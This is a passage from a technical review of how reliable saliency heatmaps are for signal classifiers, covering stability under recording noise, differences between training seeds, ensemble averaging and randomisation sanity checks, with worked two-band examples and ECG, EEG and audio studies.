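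Grad-CAM favoured the usable part of the image, but it also highlighted objects that could not have influenced the prediction. The experiment used photographs, but the cause is that Grad-CAM applies the same weight to every position in a feature map, which it also does for spectrograms. If a network ignores everything above 4,000 Hz, its Grad-CAM map could still have bright patches above that frequency, wherever the recording contains energy that activates the network's filters.

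This error does not occur in networks that average each final feature map into one number before computing the class scores, as the ECG network of Ragonesi and colleagues does. All cells in a map then have the same gradient, so averaging the gradients changes nothing. Anyone who uses Grad-CAM on a signal image should therefore check what follows the last convolutional layer, or use the cell-by-cell version, which takes no more computation.

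### Occlusion

Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square hid the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, and the network's first choice became "tennis ball", for the ball that was still visible. With the class score in place of the probability, the formula is

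Occlusion(patch) = S(x) − S(x with the patch covered)

Saturation also affects occlusion, even though occlusion makes large changes to the input. Silencing the low band of (1, 1) leaves the score at 1, and so does silencing the high band, so the heatmap is again (0, 0). Only silencing both bands together shows that the score depends on them. This matters for sounds with many overtones, since a network may recognise a note with any one of its stripes missing.

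The researcher must also choose what to put in the covered patch, which is the same problem as choosing a baseline. Bandstra and colleagues had to make this choice for two related methods that hide many random parts of the input. They filled each gap with the matching piece of an average background spectrum, scaled to the same number of counts, because filling it with the average of the whole spectrum, as one would use grey in a photograph, could create a very unusual feature. Of the fillings they compared, the background spectrum disturbed the class scores least.

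For networks that take waveforms, *FreqRISE* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) masks frequencies, or combinations of time and frequency, instead of stretches of the recording. This can remove a hum that runs through the entire recording, which a mask over a short stretch of time can't do.

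## How much does a heatmap change when the signal is slightly noisier?

Two recordings of the same sound are never identical, because rooms, sensors and electronics all add noise. Extra noise that leaves a network's output almost unchanged can still change a gradient map completely, even when the software has computed the map correctly.

### Why a gradient can jump while the score barely moves

The two-band network, with the score min(1, x₁ + x₂), shows this when a recording is just below the ceiling. Suppose that noise raises the energy in the high band from 0.59 to 0.61:

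| | Recording (0.40, 0.59) | Recording (0.40, 0.61) |
|---|---|---|
| Class score | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient map | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients from silence | (0.40, 0.59) | (0.396, 0.604) |
| Occlusion | (0.40, 0.59) | (0.39, 0.60) |

The gradient is the slope of the score, which drops abruptly from 1 to 0 at the ceiling. Integrated gradients averages the slope over the whole path from silence, and only the last 1% of the second recording's path lies above the ceiling. Occlusion compares scores instead of slopes, so small changes in the scores change its heatmap only slightly.

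*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) defines stability as a limit on how much the heatmap may change for a given change in the input. Here the input changes by 0.02, the gradient map by 1.41 (71 times as much) and the integrated gradients map by about 0.015 (0.7 times as much). The gradient map's ratio would grow without limit if the two recordings were brought ever closer to the ceiling, one on each side.

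Deep networks have many such kinks. Most image networks use ReLU, which has a slope of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. If noise pushes no ReLU input across zero, the class score remains the same weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so the gradient map doesn't change. When an input does cross zero, the score doesn't jump, but its slope changes. One crossing may matter little, but noise in every pixel can cause many at once. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) identifies ReLU networks in particular as prone to the sharp fluctuations that make gradient maps look speckled.

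Networks built from smooth functions have no kinks, but their slopes can still change quickly. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, explain this with small ripples in the score. Suppose that the score depends on one pixel as x + 0.01 · sin(200x). The ripple never moves the score by more than 0.01, but its slope varies between −2 and 2, so the total gradient swings between −1 and 3. Changing the pixel by 0.016 is enough to go from one extreme to the other. Taking the gradient multiplies each ripple by its frequency, which is why the finest ripples tend to dominate a gradient map. ("Frequency" here means how quickly the score fluctuates as a pixel's value changes. It has nothing to do with pitch or with the frequency axis of a spectrogram.)

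Integrated gradients averages out a kink in the score if its path crosses the kink, but not if the kink runs alongside the path. If the score is max(x₁, x₂), the energy of the louder band, the recording (0.50, 0.49) gets the heatmap (0.50, 0) and the recording (0.50, 0.51) gets (0, 0.51). All the credit moves from one band to the other, although the score rises by only 0.01. Such switches can occur in many image networks because they contain max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block of a feature map.

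### What averaging over noisy copies cures, and what it blurs

Sarpong and Commey point out that SmoothGrad's averaging in effect estimates the gradient of a smoothed network, whose score for any input is the original network's average score over noisy versions of that input. The smoothed network has no kinks. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each band and a very large number of copies, SmoothGrad gives the two recordings in the table (0.53, 0.53) and (0.47, 0.47) instead of (1, 1) and (0, 0).

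Averaging also flattens ripples. Noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the slope of a ripple of frequency ω by

e^(−σ²ω²/2)

For ω = 200, noise of 0.02 leaves 0.03% of the slope of the ripple above. The gradient then stays between 0.999 and 1.001, which describes the overall trend well.

The same formula shows that noise can also suppress fluctuations that may matter. A slower ripple, 0.1 · sin(10x), moves the score by up to 0.1 in either direction. Noise of 0.02 preserves 98% of its slope, but noise of 0.3 preserves only 1%. Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that the noise level determines which fluctuations the heatmap shows. For a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging, they prove that heatmaps of the same input can contradict each other at different noise levels. They suggest either calculating a suitable noise level for each network and dataset or averaging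 over many levels. They experimented only on photographs, though their proofs are not specific to them.

It is also unclear how much of the speckle should be removed. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* leaves open whether it reflects real features of the trained network or a limitation of the method. If the network does respond erratically to tiny changes, a smooth heatmap would hide behavior that an engineer may want to know about. VarGrad shows where the gradient is unstable by plotting the variance of the noisy copies' gradients instead of their average. Plotting it beside SmoothGrad takes almost no extra computation, because both use the same gradient maps.

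SmoothGrad itself adds randomness. With 50 copies, the values 0.53 and 0.47 in the example each have a standard error of about 0.07, so two runs on the same recording can differ by more than the values for the two recordings do. Anyone who measures stability should therefore add the same random noise patterns to both recordings.

Buck and colleagues observed that SmoothGrad highlighted a wider range of regions than the plain gradient on spectrograms of machine sounds, and they took this as a sign of better stability and less noise. This is weak evidence, because blurring would also widen the highlighted regions. Comparing the maps of several slightly different recordings would be a better test.

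Another remedy is to smooth the finished heatmap. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) smoothed heatmaps of ECG waveforms before comparing them, using a filter 31 samples (62 milliseconds) long. Smoothing takes little computation, but it can blur brief details, and smoothed maps may agree with each other better than the unsmoothed maps a doctor would see.

### An ECG study of stability and faithfulness

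Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026), in *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, measured both localisation and stability on signal images. Their networks are meant to detect a prolonged QT interval. The QT interval is the time the heart's lower chambers take to activate and recover electrically, and one that is too long for the heart rate can lead to a dangerous rhythm.

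The researchers drew every heartbeat twice, once as an ordinary black trace on a grid and once with colour added beneath the QT interval. The colour follows a clinical chart that relates the interval and the heart rate to risk. The trace has the same shape, scale and position in both pictures. They then trained two copies of ResNet-18, a network pretrained on photographs, one on each kind of picture, with the same settings and random seed. The training data came from 22 healthy volunteers in a trial of drugs that lengthen the QT interval.

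The test data were ECGs of people with epilepsy. At the first visit, 17 of 873 participants were at risk according to the chart, and their recordings contained 125 at-risk beats. At a follow-up visit, 7 of 168 participants were at risk, with 49 beats. The colour network detected 85 of the 125 beats from the first visit and the monochrome network detected 23, with similar rates of false alarms. This comparison favours colour because the same chart determines both the colours and the correct answers.

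Hutchinson and colleagues computed eight kinds of heatmap for every at-risk beat. They measured stability as the cosine similarity between heatmaps after small changes to the picture. For faithfulness, they disturbed the regions that a heatmap marked as important and measured how far the predicted risk fell. The medians for the first visit include these:

| Method | Stability, colour | Stability, monochrome | Faithfulness, colour | Faithfulness, monochrome |
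|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.704 | 0.525 | 0.626 | 0.023 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.739 | 0.601 | 0.628 | 0.014 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| Occlusion | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.818 | −0.630 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.517 | −0.190 |

Grad-CAM's heatmaps were almost wholly unfaithful, although they were almost perfectly stable. ResNet-18 averages each final feature map into one number and combines these numbers with fixed weights, so the gradients that Grad-CAM computes for these maps are the same for every picture. The heatmap is therefore a sum of 7-by-7 feature maps with fixed weights, which is why small changes to the picture hardly affect it.

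Hutchinson and colleagues attribute the lack of faithfulness to the coarse grid. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, which is much wider than a drawn trace. The value of 0.003 shows that stability alone is weak evidence that a heatmap is faithful, but not that Grad-CAM is useless for every signal image, because the problem may be smaller on spectrograms, where a sound can fill several cells.

The results for the other methods support this conclusion. Occlusion was almost equally stable on both networks, but it was the most faithful method on one and the least faithful on the other. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the layers to divide the score among the inputs, gave very different heatmaps after small changes, yet its faithfulness on the colour network was 0.517.

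Colour improved stability for every method except layer-wise relevance propagation, whose heatmaps were unstable on both networks. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that a thin black line on white paper activates few of the filters the network learned from photographs, and that the score is locally flat for such images. They did not test this with arbitrary colours. They also trained only one network per encoding, so chance variation between training runs could explain part of the improvement. The results at the two visits were very similar, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the follow-up involved the same two networks and mostly the same people.

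The improvement in faithfulness is more doubtful. On the colour network, the faithfulness of a heatmap rose with the predicted risk, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.96. One likely reason is that a prediction already near zero can't fall much further, whatever part of the picture one disturbs. The monochrome network missed most at-risk beats, so its heatmaps were bound to score badly. On the only 20 beats that both networks classified correctly, the colour network kept its advantage in stability for six of seven methods but lost its advantage in faithfulness, and for the gradient map and integrated gradients the monochrome network scored higher on faithfulness.

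This problem does not excuse Grad-CAM. Its score of 0.003 and the gradient map's 0.626 come from the same network and the same beats.

### How much does ordinary recording noise matter?

Hutchinson and colleagues changed finished pictures, whereas real noise enters the signal before the software draws the picture. The difference is large on a decibel spectrogram. If background noise adds energy at −60 dB to every pixel, a tone at −20 dB changes by less than 0.1 dB, while a quiet pixel at −90 dB rises by about 30 dB. Faint noise can therefore greatly change the network's input, mainly in the quiet parts of the picture.

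Few studies have yet measured this directly on signals, and most of them used waveforms. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* (2026) added random noise with a tenth of the signal's power to single heartbeats. The share of the Grad-CAM heatmap on the QRS complex, the tall spike in each beat, fell from 61.4% to 58.9%, and the average shift stayed within 3.8%. These changes are small, but a heatmap can change within a region without changing that region's total share. The result also doesn't cover gradient maps, which are more likely to be unstable.

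Sengupta and colleagues found that integrated gradients were stable under small random noise on simulated EEG. Their reliability score is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between the original heatmap and the heatmaps of noisy copies. This score can mislead comparisons between methods unless the distance ignores scale. For example, dividing every heatmap value by ten leaves the pattern unchanged, but would reduce a Δ of 1 to 0.1 and raise the reliability from 0.5 to 0.91.

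With much stronger noise, the results depend on the network. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026) tested several large networks pretrained on EEG recordings. They added white noise with the same power as the signal, and then with about three times its power. Some networks' heatmaps became more diffuse, while others barely changed. They used methods related to the three discussed here and averaged each map over many recordings, which can hide large changes in individual heatmaps. At the higher noise level, accuracy also fell by between 6 and 20 percentage points, so some change in the heatmaps would be expected.

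Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, tested ten methods on three medical image datasets with speckle noise, image compression and reduced contrast. Heatmaps were often unstable even when the change to the image was invisible. No method was best under these ordinary distortions, because some preserved the position of the highlighted regions and others the values of individual pixels. A ranking of methods for spectrograms could also depend on which of these the similarity measure compares.

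Jia, Zhu and Lv (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, warn that baseline noise or a slight movement of an electrode lead can drastically shift an ECG heatmap without changing the prediction. This is plausible given how gradients behave, but their review includes no measurements to support it. *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* showed that deliberately crafted changes, rather than ordinary noise, can alter the heatmaps of audio classifiers while the label stays the same.

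### When should a heatmap change?

Some changes are correct, because a faithful heatmap has to change if noise drowns out the sound the network was using. *CS-SHAP* (2025) gives an example from a bearing with a damaged outer ring, using Shapley values instead of gradients. The network gave the correct fault a probability of 100% without noise, 80% when the noise was as strong as the vibration signal, and 34% when the noise had ten times the signal's power. The heatmap became less distinct as the noise increased. If it had stayed equally sharp at 34%, it would have given a false impression of the network's evidence.

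*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), a study of image classifiers, avoids penalising such changes by defining stability only over nearby inputs for which the prediction stays consistent. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* (2026) tests six mild edits, chosen in advance, that should not affect a diagnosis, such as making a photograph 15% brighter. It treats the resulting stability as evidence only of robustness, not that the diagnosis or explanation is correct.

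Keeping the prediction fixed is a sensible start, but a network can reach the same label from different evidence. Even the jump from (1, 1) to (0, 0) in the two-band network is correct in a narrow sense, because a little more energy stops raising the output once it reaches the ceiling.

A better check is to remove the same sounds from the clean and the noisy recording and compare the effects. Suppose a network detects worn bearings by a whine at 3,000 Hz, and in a noisy recording the heatmap moves to a rattle at 800 Hz. If filtering out the whine lowers the class score a lot in the clean recording but hardly at all in the noisy one, and filtering out the rattle does the opposite, the network has switched to different evidence and the heatmap correctly reflects that. If each removal has the same effect in both recordings, only the heatmap has changed.

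Removing sounds together as well as separately can show whether a heatmap exaggerates a change. In the network with the score max(x₁, x₂), the noise made integrated gradients move all the credit from one band to the other. But silencing the louder band lowers the score by only 0.01 in either recording, because the other band is almost as loud. Silencing both lowers it by 0.50 in one recording and 0.51 in the other. The network could use either band before and after the noise, so the heatmap greatly exaggerates the change.

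*Beyond Reconstruction* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) evaluates nine networks that remove eye, muscle and motion artefacts from EEG recordings. These networks output a waveform and have no class score, so the heatmaps explain the total energy that the network removes. The paper measures how much a heatmap changes under small disturbances and, as a separate property, whether disturbing the highlighted inputs changes what the network removes. Lam and colleagues warn that neither measurement is definitive evidence that a network separates artefacts from brain activity correctly.

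For a spectrogram, the noise in such a test should be added to the waveform before computing the spectrogram, and should preferably be real background noise from the same kind of sensor. The test also needs several noise samples, because a single one may cross a kink or miss it by chance.

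## Do two networks trained from different random starts give the same heatmap?

Training the same architecture twice on the same recordings with different random seeds usually produces two different networks, because the seed determines the starting weights and the order in which training goes through the recordings. The two networks may be equally accurate, yet their heatmaps for the same recording can differ a great deal, even with no noise added to the input.

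### How equal accuracy can hide different networks

Suppose the two-band network has no ceiling, so that its class score is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and training has to find the two weights. Suppose also that the two bands are equally loud in every training recording and that the correct score is this loudness. Any two weights that add up to 1 then give perfect scores.

Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the error times the energy in its band. The energies are equal, so both weights always change by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant. Network A therefore goes from (0.8, 0) to (0.9, 0.1), and network B goes from (0, 0.8) to (0.1, 0.9).

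A and B give identical scores on any test set collected in the same way. But for the recording (1, 1), the gradient map is (0.9, 0.1) for A and (0.1, 0.9) for B. Occlusion and integrated gradients with a silent baseline give the same two maps. All these heatmaps are correct, since A depends mainly on the low band and B on the high one. A recording with only the high band, (0, 1), would reveal the difference, because A would score it 0.1 and B would score it 0.9.

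Real signals offer many such choices. A note has several overtones, and the 12 leads of an ECG all show the same heartbeat. But networks with different weights can still give the same heatmap. For example, swapping two filters together with their connections reorders the weights without changing the network's output or its heatmap.

### Thirty networks per setting, on photographs

The most detailed early measurements come from photographs. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten classes. The copies differed only in their random choices, and their accuracy lay between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each photograph, the researchers computed a heatmap from every copy and then a signal-to-noise ratio:

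SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

μ is the average of the 30 heatmaps, σ is a map of each pixel's standard deviation across them, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. For networks A and B above, μ is (0.5, 0.5) and σ is (0.4, 0.4), so the ratio is 0.71/0.57 = 1.25. When the ratio is below 1, the part of a heatmap that changes from network to network is larger than the part the networks share.

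The last column below gives the approximate cosine similarity between the heatmaps of two copies, calculated from the ratio as SNR²/(1 + SNR²). This formula assumes that the heatmaps are about equally strong.

| Method | SNR, ResNet-18 | SNR, ResNet-101 | Approximate cosine, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.589 | 0.444 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.695 | 0.577 | 0.33 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.681 | 0.470 | 0.32 |
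| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.171 | 1.253 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 2.363 | 3.171 | 0.85 |

In the gradient maps, the noise was about 70% larger than the signal. For one photograph of a golf ball, which Woerl and colleagues picked as a striking case, two copies of the network highlighted areas that hardly overlapped. The ratio of noise to signal differed between classes but was unrelated to how well the networks predicted a photograph, so a confident prediction doesn't indicate that the heatmap is reproducible.

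Adding SmoothGrad to integrated gradients did not help here and slightly lowered the ratio. This makes sense because averaging over noisy copies of the input smooths the score of one network but doesn't make that network more like another.

Grad-CAM's higher SNR is harder to interpret because its maps normally contain no negative scores, which alone raises the ratio. Even unrelated maps filled with random scores between 0 and 1 would have an SNR of 1.7. Woerl and colleagues got a similar ranking with structural similarity on four photographs, but structural similarity is also higher when maps have the same average brightness. Even for top-layer Grad-CAM, they found pairs of networks whose maps could lead to different interpretations.

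### What makes the heatmaps vary more

To test how network design affects the ratio, Woerl and colleagues trained 20 networks on small pictures of clothing for each combination of depth, width and layer type. Widening the networks from 4 towards 128 filters raised the ratio roughly in proportion to the square root of the width, as expected if the filters' random differences partly cancel out. Adding layers lowered the ratio, and the largest drop came from adding nonlinear parts, either ReLU or max pooling.

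The simplest linear networks did best because their training problem is convex, so every low point of the error is equally low. With enough varied data there is only one low point and all runs end up near it, whereas nonlinear networks have many separate ones.

Replacing ReLU with a smooth function does not solve this problem. When Woerl and colleagues did so in another network, VGG19, its gradient maps still had a ratio of only 0.585. So the kinks in ReLU, which make gradient maps jump when a recording gets slightly noisier, are not the main reason the maps differ between training runs.

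Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, had already found a similar contrast between convex and non-convex training. They trained a simple classifier to tell which of two models a heatmap came from. Consistency is 100% if the classifier does no better than chance and 0% if it is always right. Networks that detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays had a consistency of about 33%, although only the seed or the order of the data had changed. Support vector machines, whose training problem is convex, reached 94% on handwritten digits. The measure is very strict because a classifier can pick up systematic differences too small for a doctor to notice. A score of 33% therefore does not mean that the networks highlighted different parts of the lung.

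Random starting weights explain only part of the variation. When Woerl and colleagues gave every copy of ResNet-18 the same starting weights and varied only the other random choices, the ratio rose from 0.694 to 0.830. (The 0.694 differs from the 0.589 above because it comes from a separate comparison.) About 70% of the noise variance remained, relative to the signal. Reporting the starting weights is therefore not enough to make a heatmap reproducible.

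### Networks that share pretrained filters

Many networks for signal images start with filters trained on photographs, which can make heatmaps from different training runs much more alike. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, studied networks that predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures. They kept the pretrained filters fixed and trained only the final layers. They did this ten times for each of six architectures, with new starting weights and a new data split each time. The average correlation between Grad-CAM maps from different runs was 0.99 for four architectures, 0.85 for the fifth and 0.78 for the sixth.

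Before a final pruning step, the feature maps that Grad-CAM adds up were identical in all ten runs, so the runs could differ only in how they selected and weighted the maps. Agreement was much weaker between architectures, which have different filters.

VGG16 and VGG19, two of the architectures with a correlation of 0.99, had not learned anything specific to authenticity. Their predictions followed the general quality of the picture and were almost unrelated to authenticity once Re Depaolini and Hasson controlled for quality. Their heatmaps were reproducible but would have misled anyone looking for the cues that make a picture seem authentic.

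Shinya and colleagues used the same kind of network for infant cries. Retraining its final layers would probably give similar Grad-CAM maps, but this similarity would only weakly support any claim about premature babies, because every run would apply the same filters to the cries.

### Evidence from signals

Few studies have compared heatmaps across seeds on signals, and comparisons on spectrograms are especially hard to find. The largest test used ECG waveforms instead of images. For each of nine diagnoses, Arends and colleagues trained ten networks with different seeds on 871,273 ECGs, each reduced to one representative heartbeat. All the networks separated patients with and without the diagnosis well. They then correlated the heatmaps from different seeds for 12 heatmap methods.

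For most methods the average correlation was between 0.41 and 0.65. SmoothGrad had the highest, 0.82, and the lowest was 0.29, for Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by a modified gradient map. The average over all methods was 0.57 even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, where one might expect only a few parts of the heartbeat to be relevant. Evidently, a very large training set doesn't make the heatmaps of different networks agree.

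Grad-CAM's agreement varied the most of any method (standard deviation 0.39). Woerl and colleagues had suggested top-layer Grad-CAM, as the method least affected by training noise, for cases where training many networks is impractical. The ECG results are a good reason to check this advice before relying on it for signals. SmoothGrad's high score may come partly from the shape of the ECG, because its maps still somewhat resembled the originals when random weights replaced the trained ones.

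Which method is more reproducible also depends on the data. *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* (2025) compared ten retrained networks on genetic data. The median variation in a feature's importance was 38% of its average for gradient maps and about 45% for integrated gradients. On photographs, integrated gradients had been the more reproducible of the two.

There is indirect evidence that spectrogram heatmaps may differ between training runs. In *Rethinking CNN Models for Audio Classification*, Palanisamy, Singhania and Yao (2020) repeatedly fine-tuned pretrained networks to classify sounds, varying only the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the data. Combining the runs improved accuracy, which can happen only if the networks make different mistakes, so they had not all learned the same thing. The accuracy gain doesn't show how much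 their heatmaps differed.

### Averaging over many networks

The usual remedy is to train many networks and average their heatmaps. If the random part of each pixel's score has a standard deviation of σ and is independent between networks, averaging over n networks reduces that standard deviation to σ/√n. The shared part stays the same, so the signal-to-noise ratio grows in proportion to √n. Averaging 30 networks would raise the gradient map's ratio about 5.5-fold, from 0.589 to 3.2. Doubling the ratio from there would take 120 networks.

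This requires 30 training runs, plus 30 heatmaps for every recording. Integrated gradients with 300 steps would therefore need 9,000 gradient maps per recording. This is practical for small networks, and Woerl and colleagues ran all their experiments on one PC, but the amount of computation would be a serious obstacle for large networks.

Wickstrøm, Mikalsen and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Ensembles for Reliable and Explainable Predictions of Clinical Time Series*, tested averaging on ECG waveforms of 96 time steps. They used class activation maps, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, to find signs of a heart attack. Two single networks shared 57% of their five highest-scoring time steps on average, while two groups of ten networks shared 82%. For the top 15 time steps, the overlap rose from 67% to 88%. (Chance alone would give about 5% and 16%.)

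Greater agreement between heatmaps came with only slightly better accuracy. Wickstrøm and colleagues also made artificial signals in which an upward or downward spike determined the class, and counted nine time steps in and around the spike as relevant. The top nine time steps in the heatmaps contained 70.3% of these for single networks and 73.6% for groups of ten. Single networks already shared 89% of their top ten time steps, so many of the steps they wrongly highlighted were the same from one network to the next, and averaging can't remove errors that all the networks share. Some of the nine steps may also have been of little use to the networks, in which case leaving them out was correct.

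The number of networks combined also matters. Watson and colleagues found that combining networks did not solve the problem of inconsistent heatmaps, but they combined only three for chest X-rays, which would reduce independent noise by a factor of just 1.7.

The average of the gradient maps is the gradient map of the networks' average class score. The same is true of integrated gradients if all networks use the same baseline. The averaged map therefore explains a system that averages the scores of all 30 networks, but not any single network. For A and B, the average is (0.5, 0.5), which describes neither. This equality does not hold for Grad-CAM, because each map's negative values are set to zero before the maps are averaged.

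Showing the standard deviation beside the average helps reveal such cases. Wickstrøm and colleagues deleted every time step whose standard deviation was at or above the average for that recording. In one recording of a heart attack, this reduced three highlighted regions to one, a steep rise that doctors also associate with the condition. The result is plausible, but the filter can delete real evidence. It would remove both bands for networks A and B, although each network depends strongly on one of them.

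### Averaging over many recordings

Another option, which takes less computation, is to keep one network and combine its heatmaps for many inputs. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called OSCAR. The method checks whether a network relies on a shortcut, such as a person's gender when it should be classifying hair colour. OSCAR divides each heatmap into regions, ranks the regions by their average score, and takes each region's median rank over all test images. It then compares this ranking with those of two other networks, one trained on balanced data and one trained to recognise gender.

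On photographs of faces, the correlations between these rankings stayed steady when Achara and colleagues retrained the networks with different seeds. They did not measure how much the individual heatmaps varied. All the networks started from weights pretrained on photographs, which probably made the networks more alike.

Combining recordings removes only the variation that changes from one recording to the next. If a network scores a random patch too highly in one spectrogram and a different patch in another, the errors cancel out. But network A relies more on the low band in every recording and B on the high band, so their rankings would remain opposite however many recordings were combined. Agreement between the rankings of retrained networks is good evidence that they rely on similar bands overall.

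The regions must mean the same thing in every image. Achara and colleagues used cropped faces, in which the eyes are always in about the same place. On a spectrogram, frequency bands meet this condition, but time intervals often don't, because a click can come at any moment. Heartbeats are an exception if the software lines them up first.

### Explaining the network or explaining the signal

Whether variation between seeds is a problem depends on the purpose of the heatmap. An engineer who wants to know why an installed fault detector raised an alarm needs the heatmap of that particular network. If a network from another training run relies on a different cue, its heatmap should be different. The engineer therefore has to check the heatmaps again after every retraining, even if the accuracy hasn't changed.

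For a researcher who wants to learn which frequencies change in a disease, any part of the heatmap that depends on the seed is an error, because the seed has nothing to do with the disease. Woerl and colleagues were mainly concerned with this second use. They stress that heatmaps that vary between networks are not necessarily wrong, but must sometimes be incomplete, since one network may use only some of the features that distinguish a class.

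Some evidence suggests that retrained networks really do use a signal differently. *Can We Trust Concept Based ECG Explanations* (2026) tested networks that detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Instead of heatmaps, it used scores for whether a network's internal representation of a concept, such as irregular timing, pushed the prediction up or down. The direction could reverse after retraining from a different start, and only three of nine results were consistent across five networks. This evidence is only suggestive, because the concept scores are estimates with errors of their own.

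As with noisy recordings, removing the same sound from both networks' input can show whether their heatmaps differ because one network relies on that sound more than the other. Silencing the low band of (1, 1) lowers A's score by 0.9 and B's by 0.1, so the heatmaps differ here because A relies more on that band.

Claims about the signal are best supported by training many networks and reporting both the average heatmap and how often each region recurs. An average of (0.5, 0.5) can mean that every network uses both bands, or that half use one band and half use the other. Even a region that recurs every time may reflect how the recordings were made and not the disease or fault. Thirty networks trained on recordings of the worn bearings in the humming room may all learn the hum, so recordings from a second room would be more useful than thirty more networks.

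## Does the heatmap depend on what the network has learned?

A heatmap can change too much when a signal gets noisier or someone retrains the network, but it can also stay the same when it should change. If a network that has learned nothing produces nearly the same heatmap as a trained one, the heatmap can't show what the trained network learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some heatmaps for photographs look strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. They proposed two tests to detect heatmaps that depend too little on the network. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and the other shuffles the labels of its training data.

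### How the randomisation tests work

The weight test starts with a trained network and its heatmaps for a set of inputs. The researcher replaces the last layer's weights with random numbers, recomputes the heatmaps, and measures how similar they are to the originals. The researcher then repeats these steps for each earlier layer in turn until no trained weights remain. A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others trained, to show which layers the heatmap depends on most.

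For the label test, the researcher shuffles the labels of the training data, so that a recording of a worn bearing may be labelled "healthy", and trains a new network on them. The labels no longer have any real connection to the recordings, so the network can only memorise them. Adebayo and colleagues trained until the network got more than 95% of the training examples right, but on new examples it did no better than guessing. If the heatmaps of a network trained on shuffled labels match those of a properly trained one, they don't show how the inputs relate to their correct labels.

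### The results on photographs

Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, randomising its weights in 17 steps. They also used smaller networks that classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests, so the researchers counted these methods as passing.

Guided Backprop is a version of the gradient map that discards negative gradients at every ReLU on the way back through the network. It failed because its heatmaps stayed the same however many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which builds on those heatmaps, failed in the same way. When the labels were random, Guided Backprop's maps changed visibly but still gave most of the digit a positive score.

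The result for integrated gradients depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of the network had been randomised, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high when the comparison ignored the signs of the scores. When the signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same drop, to near zero, when only the last layer was randomised.

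Grad-CAM passed less clearly than later summaries suggest. When Adebayo and colleagues measured structural similarity on Inception v3, Grad-CAM scored at the top of the range, close to the two guided methods that had failed. In their survey, Sarpong and Commey describe the evidence for the Grad-CAM family as partial. They list integrated gradients as passing both tests, which is reasonable only for maps that show the signs of the attributions.

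### Why a heatmap can stay the same

One cause is multiplication by the input. Suppose the two-band network has the class score 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂, and that the low band of a recording is ten times as strong as the high band, (10, 1). Now replace the weights with two random numbers, −0.4 and 0.7:

| | Trained network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | (0.9, 0.1) | (−0.4, 0.7) |
| Integrated gradients from silence | (9, 0.1) | (−4, 0.7) |
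| The same, absolute values | (9, 0.1) | (4, 0.7) |

The gradient map now gives the high band the larger score. Integrated gradients multiplies each weight by the band's distance from silence, so the low band's score is still by far the larger in magnitude, although its sign has flipped. The cosine similarity between the two integrated gradients maps is −0.98 with signs and 0.99 without them. If the heatmap shows only the magnitude of each score as brightness, a viewer would hardly notice that the network had lost everything it had learned.

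Other random weights would usually give a similar result. If both weights come from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the stronger band gets the larger absolute score in 94% of random networks.

Adebayo and colleagues found that this copying is most obvious when the background is zero, as in images of handwritten digits. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) gives an example in which the gradient map was multiplied by the input, and the heatmap still showed the shape of a handwritten 3 even though the network had been trained on random labels.

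The other cause is the structure of convolutional networks. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a very simple network, which slides a single small filter over the picture, applies ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the ReLUs around it are active. In a uniform area, these ReLUs are all in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, their states differ, so the edge stands out even if the filter is random.

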